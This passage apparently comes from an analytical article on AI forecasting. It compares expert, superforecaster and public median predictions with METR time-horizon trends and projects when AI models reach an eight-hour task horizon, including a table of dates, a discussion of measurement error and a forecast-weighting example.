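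A trend line would have helped the panel most. METR gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on the starting year, and reports that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. This table shows roughly when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | From 1.5 hours on April 20 | From 3.1 hours on May 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | August 2027 | February 2027 |
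| 131 days (since 2023) | March 2027 | November 2026 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | November 2026 | September 2026 |

All six dates are earlier than any of the panel's three medians. The slowest trend and the lower starting score, both available to the panellists when the survey opened, give a date of August 2027.

A forecaster should allow for a break in the trend, but METR's data gave no particular reason to expect one between 1.5 and eight hours. In Fithian's analysis, each doubling of the time a person needs for a task, beyond 30 minutes, made the task harder by about the same amount.

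METR's newest results are from November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the abilities most useful for AI research and describes them as "getting harder to measure". For this update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its test. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

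May's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is still the clearest comparison with the forecast, because it measures the same thing on the same version of the test, but it is already well out of date. Even METR's slowest trend gives one doubling, to 6.2 hours, in the 196 days from May 8 to November 20. Reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish a working week's task suggest five to seven hours. Naam's estimates for OpenAI's and Google's own models imply six to seven hours, far less than the 26.7 hours for the best model of any company.

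Measurement error alone could determine whether the best models have passed eight hours. METR bases its human times on successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts makes the horizons 28% to 47% longer, which would raise a 6.2-hour horizon to about 8 or 9 hours.

AI has probably reached the eight-hour mark or will reach it within a few months. After only seven months, the experts' median date of 2030 looks about three years too late, the superforecasters' 2028 a year or more, and the public's 2037 about ten years, though one early result can't prove that a 50% forecast was wrong.

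The question wasn't about when AI will take over a programmer's whole working day, though 2030 may still turn out to be the right date for that.

The weighting model shows how much error the median could have added to a forecast. Suppose that in April Greta had used the trend since 2023 to arrive at an estimate of March 2027. Giving the experts' median a weight of 0.2 would have moved her estimate to about November 2027, and a weight of 0.5 would have moved it to late 2028. If AI reaches eight hours by early 2027, the median would have made her estimate about eight months too late at the smaller weight and about 20 months too late at the larger one.
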